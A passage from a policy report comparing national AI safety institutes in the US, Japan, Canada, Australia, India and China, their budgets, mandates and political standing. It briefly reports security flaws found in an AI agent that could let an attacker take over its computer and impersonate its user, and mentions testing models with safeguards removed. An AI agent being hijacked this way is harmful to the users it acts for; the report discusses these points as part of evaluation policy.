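The new government changed the centre's priorities. In March its parent agency, NIST, listed them as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The centre therefore has to promote the industry whose models it tests. This need not prevent good testing, since Singapore's IMDA has a similar double role, but it gives the centre a reason to be gentler with American models than with Chinese ones.

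The centre continued to find flaws, including two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said that a skilled attacker could have used them to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites, and that it fixed them within one business day. The product was already on sale, so the test did not affect its release.

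NIST (2026) says that developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers would then not learn what it could do if somebody bypassed those safeguards. Developers must trust an institute a great deal to hand over such a version, so the centre's access is more than a formality.

Its position inside the government became much weaker in 2026. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The June executive order assigned classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency.

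The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos that month, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Officials close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff, argued over it.

The administration also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep testing and, as far as possible, publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that its reports had warned companies about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. ABC News later overstated the change when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed assessments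 of two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and some joint work with the British institute. An American hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model may therefore find an official report on the faults of only the Chinese one.

The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among its duties. In November the centre published draft guidance for comment on evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model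 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) carried a report that three senior officials from the US AI testing centre would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that by November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political advisers could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more influence and money.

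Both could happen. British testers are also close to their head of government, which seems to have helped them. But the British institute publishes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers ignore or soften a finding.

The American body still has the form of a safety institute, although its name no longer includes the word "safety". It also functions as one, because its capable staff test real models and find faults in them. Its effect has been mixed. A developer fixed a product because of its work, but the US government took little notice of that work when deciding whether a model could stay on sale.

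### Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. In 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo. It also ran and judged models in joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, lists designing evaluations and researching possible standards among the institute's tasks. The institute writes methods and takes part in tests, but it is unknown whether any developer has changed a model because of it.

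Japan is centralized, but its AI safety institute has evidently not built a public record comparable to Britain's. Foreign observers may underrate the institute because some of its work appears only in Japanese, but leading developers name British testers in their published documents and rarely name Japanese ones.

Canada opened its institute in November 2024. The 2024 federal budget provides five years of funding, which CFG considered modest but stable. Research councils and universities do much of the work. In the joint tests, the institute judged answers from models that others ran, a substantive role but a narrower one than Britain's.

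Australia did some of the work of an AI safety institute before it had one, whereas a country that mimics others creates the institute first. It joined the agreement to create an international network of institutes in May 2024, and scientists at Data61 then helped the government to run models in two joint exercises. Ministers did not announce an Australian AI Safety Institute until November 2025, and it was to open early the next year. A researcher counting institutes would have missed this earlier work. The institute is too new to judge whether it has added much to what Data61 could already do.

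### India's network of partner institutions

India announced its institute in January 2025. A small national hub, part of the government's IndiaAI programme, coordinates separate projects at universities and research institutes. India chose this arrangement over building a central laboratory. The projects include detecting deepfakes, reducing bias, and removing the influence of specific training data from a model.

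Although the institutes share a name, these subjects are some distance from the British institute's concerns. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with the benefits of AI and appeal more to developing countries. They noted that Indian discussions focused on health, education and farming. An Indian hospital is more likely to be harmed by a diagnostic tool that works badly in Tamil than by an unreleased American model.

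India's network is cheap to start and uses experts where they already work, but it would make testing unreleased models awkward. A developer lending a model with its safeguards removed would have to trust the locks, computers and staff at every university that needs a copy, rather than at a single laboratory. If six universities each need one, the developer will probably refuse or insist that one of them do all the work. India could avoid this by giving one partner a secure laboratory.

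India's institute is a network spread over many cities, which more likely reflects where the researchers are than an adaptation to federalism. Many of the country's leading technical institutes belong to the national government, and the states have no obvious say in the programme. India chose to make its institute different in form and function, and the institute's effect on products is unknown.

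### China's association

Foreigners have compared two Chinese bodies with AI safety institutes. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the earlier one, the Chinese AI Safety Network, and could not tell whether the projects on its English-language website were its own or work that its members would have done anyway. The network had no website in Chinese, which suggests that its intended audience was abroad.

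The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It appears to exist mainly to give Chinese experts a joint voice in international discussions and to give foreign institutes a point of contact. Members can test models in their own laboratories, but the association is not a government laboratory to which developers submit models.

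The association is set up somewhat like a testing body but does little testing. China checks AI before release by other means, which anyone looking only for an institute would miss. Since 2023, its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and regulators can enforce this. The assessments partly cover political content, so they aren't equivalent to British safety tests.

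A country without a recognisable AI safety institute has no natural representative to send when other countries' testers meet. Adopting the familiar form can therefore be diplomatically useful, even if nobody at the institute ever tests a model.

### Whether this is mimicry or translation

Pritchett and colleagues' account of mimicry predicts an office that looks right, keeps its budget and does little. The American centre is almost the opposite. It has expert staff and real access to models, but little money, no permanent director and a name that keeps changing. Its resemblance to a respected foreign institute did not protect it when the White House pushed it aside.

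Translation doesn't fit the American case well either. It would require officials to have changed the programme because they found a problem with it, but Lutnick's renaming followed an election and expressed a general dislike of regulation. The centre's move towards the White House is a closer match, since an official named poor coordination as the problem, but the move is too recent to show whether coordination has improved.

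India's network is the best candidate for translation because it kept the idea of a national institute but changed its structure and subjects. The case would be stronger if the network's projects had led hospitals or companies to fix their systems. China's association comes closest to mimicry, though it adopted the form of an institute for diplomatic reasons and does not seem to be hiding a failure to test. Japan's and Canada's institutes do less of the British institute's most visible work. They may have deliberately chosen a smaller task or may be weak copies, and the available evidence doesn't show which. Australia's new institute fits neither category yet because it has no record.

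### Money, companies and federalism

The institutes in all four federations have produced less public work than Britain's, but where their budgets are known, they are also much smaller, so the difference may not be evidence that federalism weakens these institutes. Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, less than a tenth of the British budget.

The difference in budgets affects what testers can find. The British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent given more computing time can try more routes into a system. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and each institute spends half its budget on such evaluations.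 Britain could afford at least 40 a year, the United States five and Canada three. An institute with little money could run more tests by spending less on each, but it might then pass a dangerous model because the agent ran out of time.

Federalism does not explain the small budgets. National governments in all four federations can pay for a laboratory without asking their states or provinces, and the US government is far richer than Britain's. The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). That would still be about a third of what Britain spends.

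More money would not necessarily have given the centre a say over Fable and Mythos, because several national agencies and advisers claimed that decision. This is fragmentation in the sense used throughout this report, and no state government was involved. Transformer argues that writing the centre's role into law would protect it, and reports on a bill that would do so. A law would probably help, but Britain's institute also began without a statute, and its purpose survived the change of governing party in 2024. Political support can therefore also protect an institute's role, for as long as that support lasts.

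The location of AI companies also affects access. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so Washington can reach them more easily than any other government can, and in September it used that position to interrupt Britain's access. Federal Canada and centralized Japan face the same risk. Britain has some advantage over them because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it has also attracted companies by being useful. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a country without large AI companies could gain access by doing good work.

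These institutes should be easy for a federation to copy, because they work mainly on developers' models and not on applications in state services. Population also matters less than Singapore's example suggests, since Britain has more than ten times as many people and still built a capable institute. To isolate the effect of federalism, an institute in Canada or Australia would need a budget and political backing close to Britain's for several years. If its testers then found as many faults as Britain's, and developers repaired them as often, federalism would be a poor explanation for the present gap.
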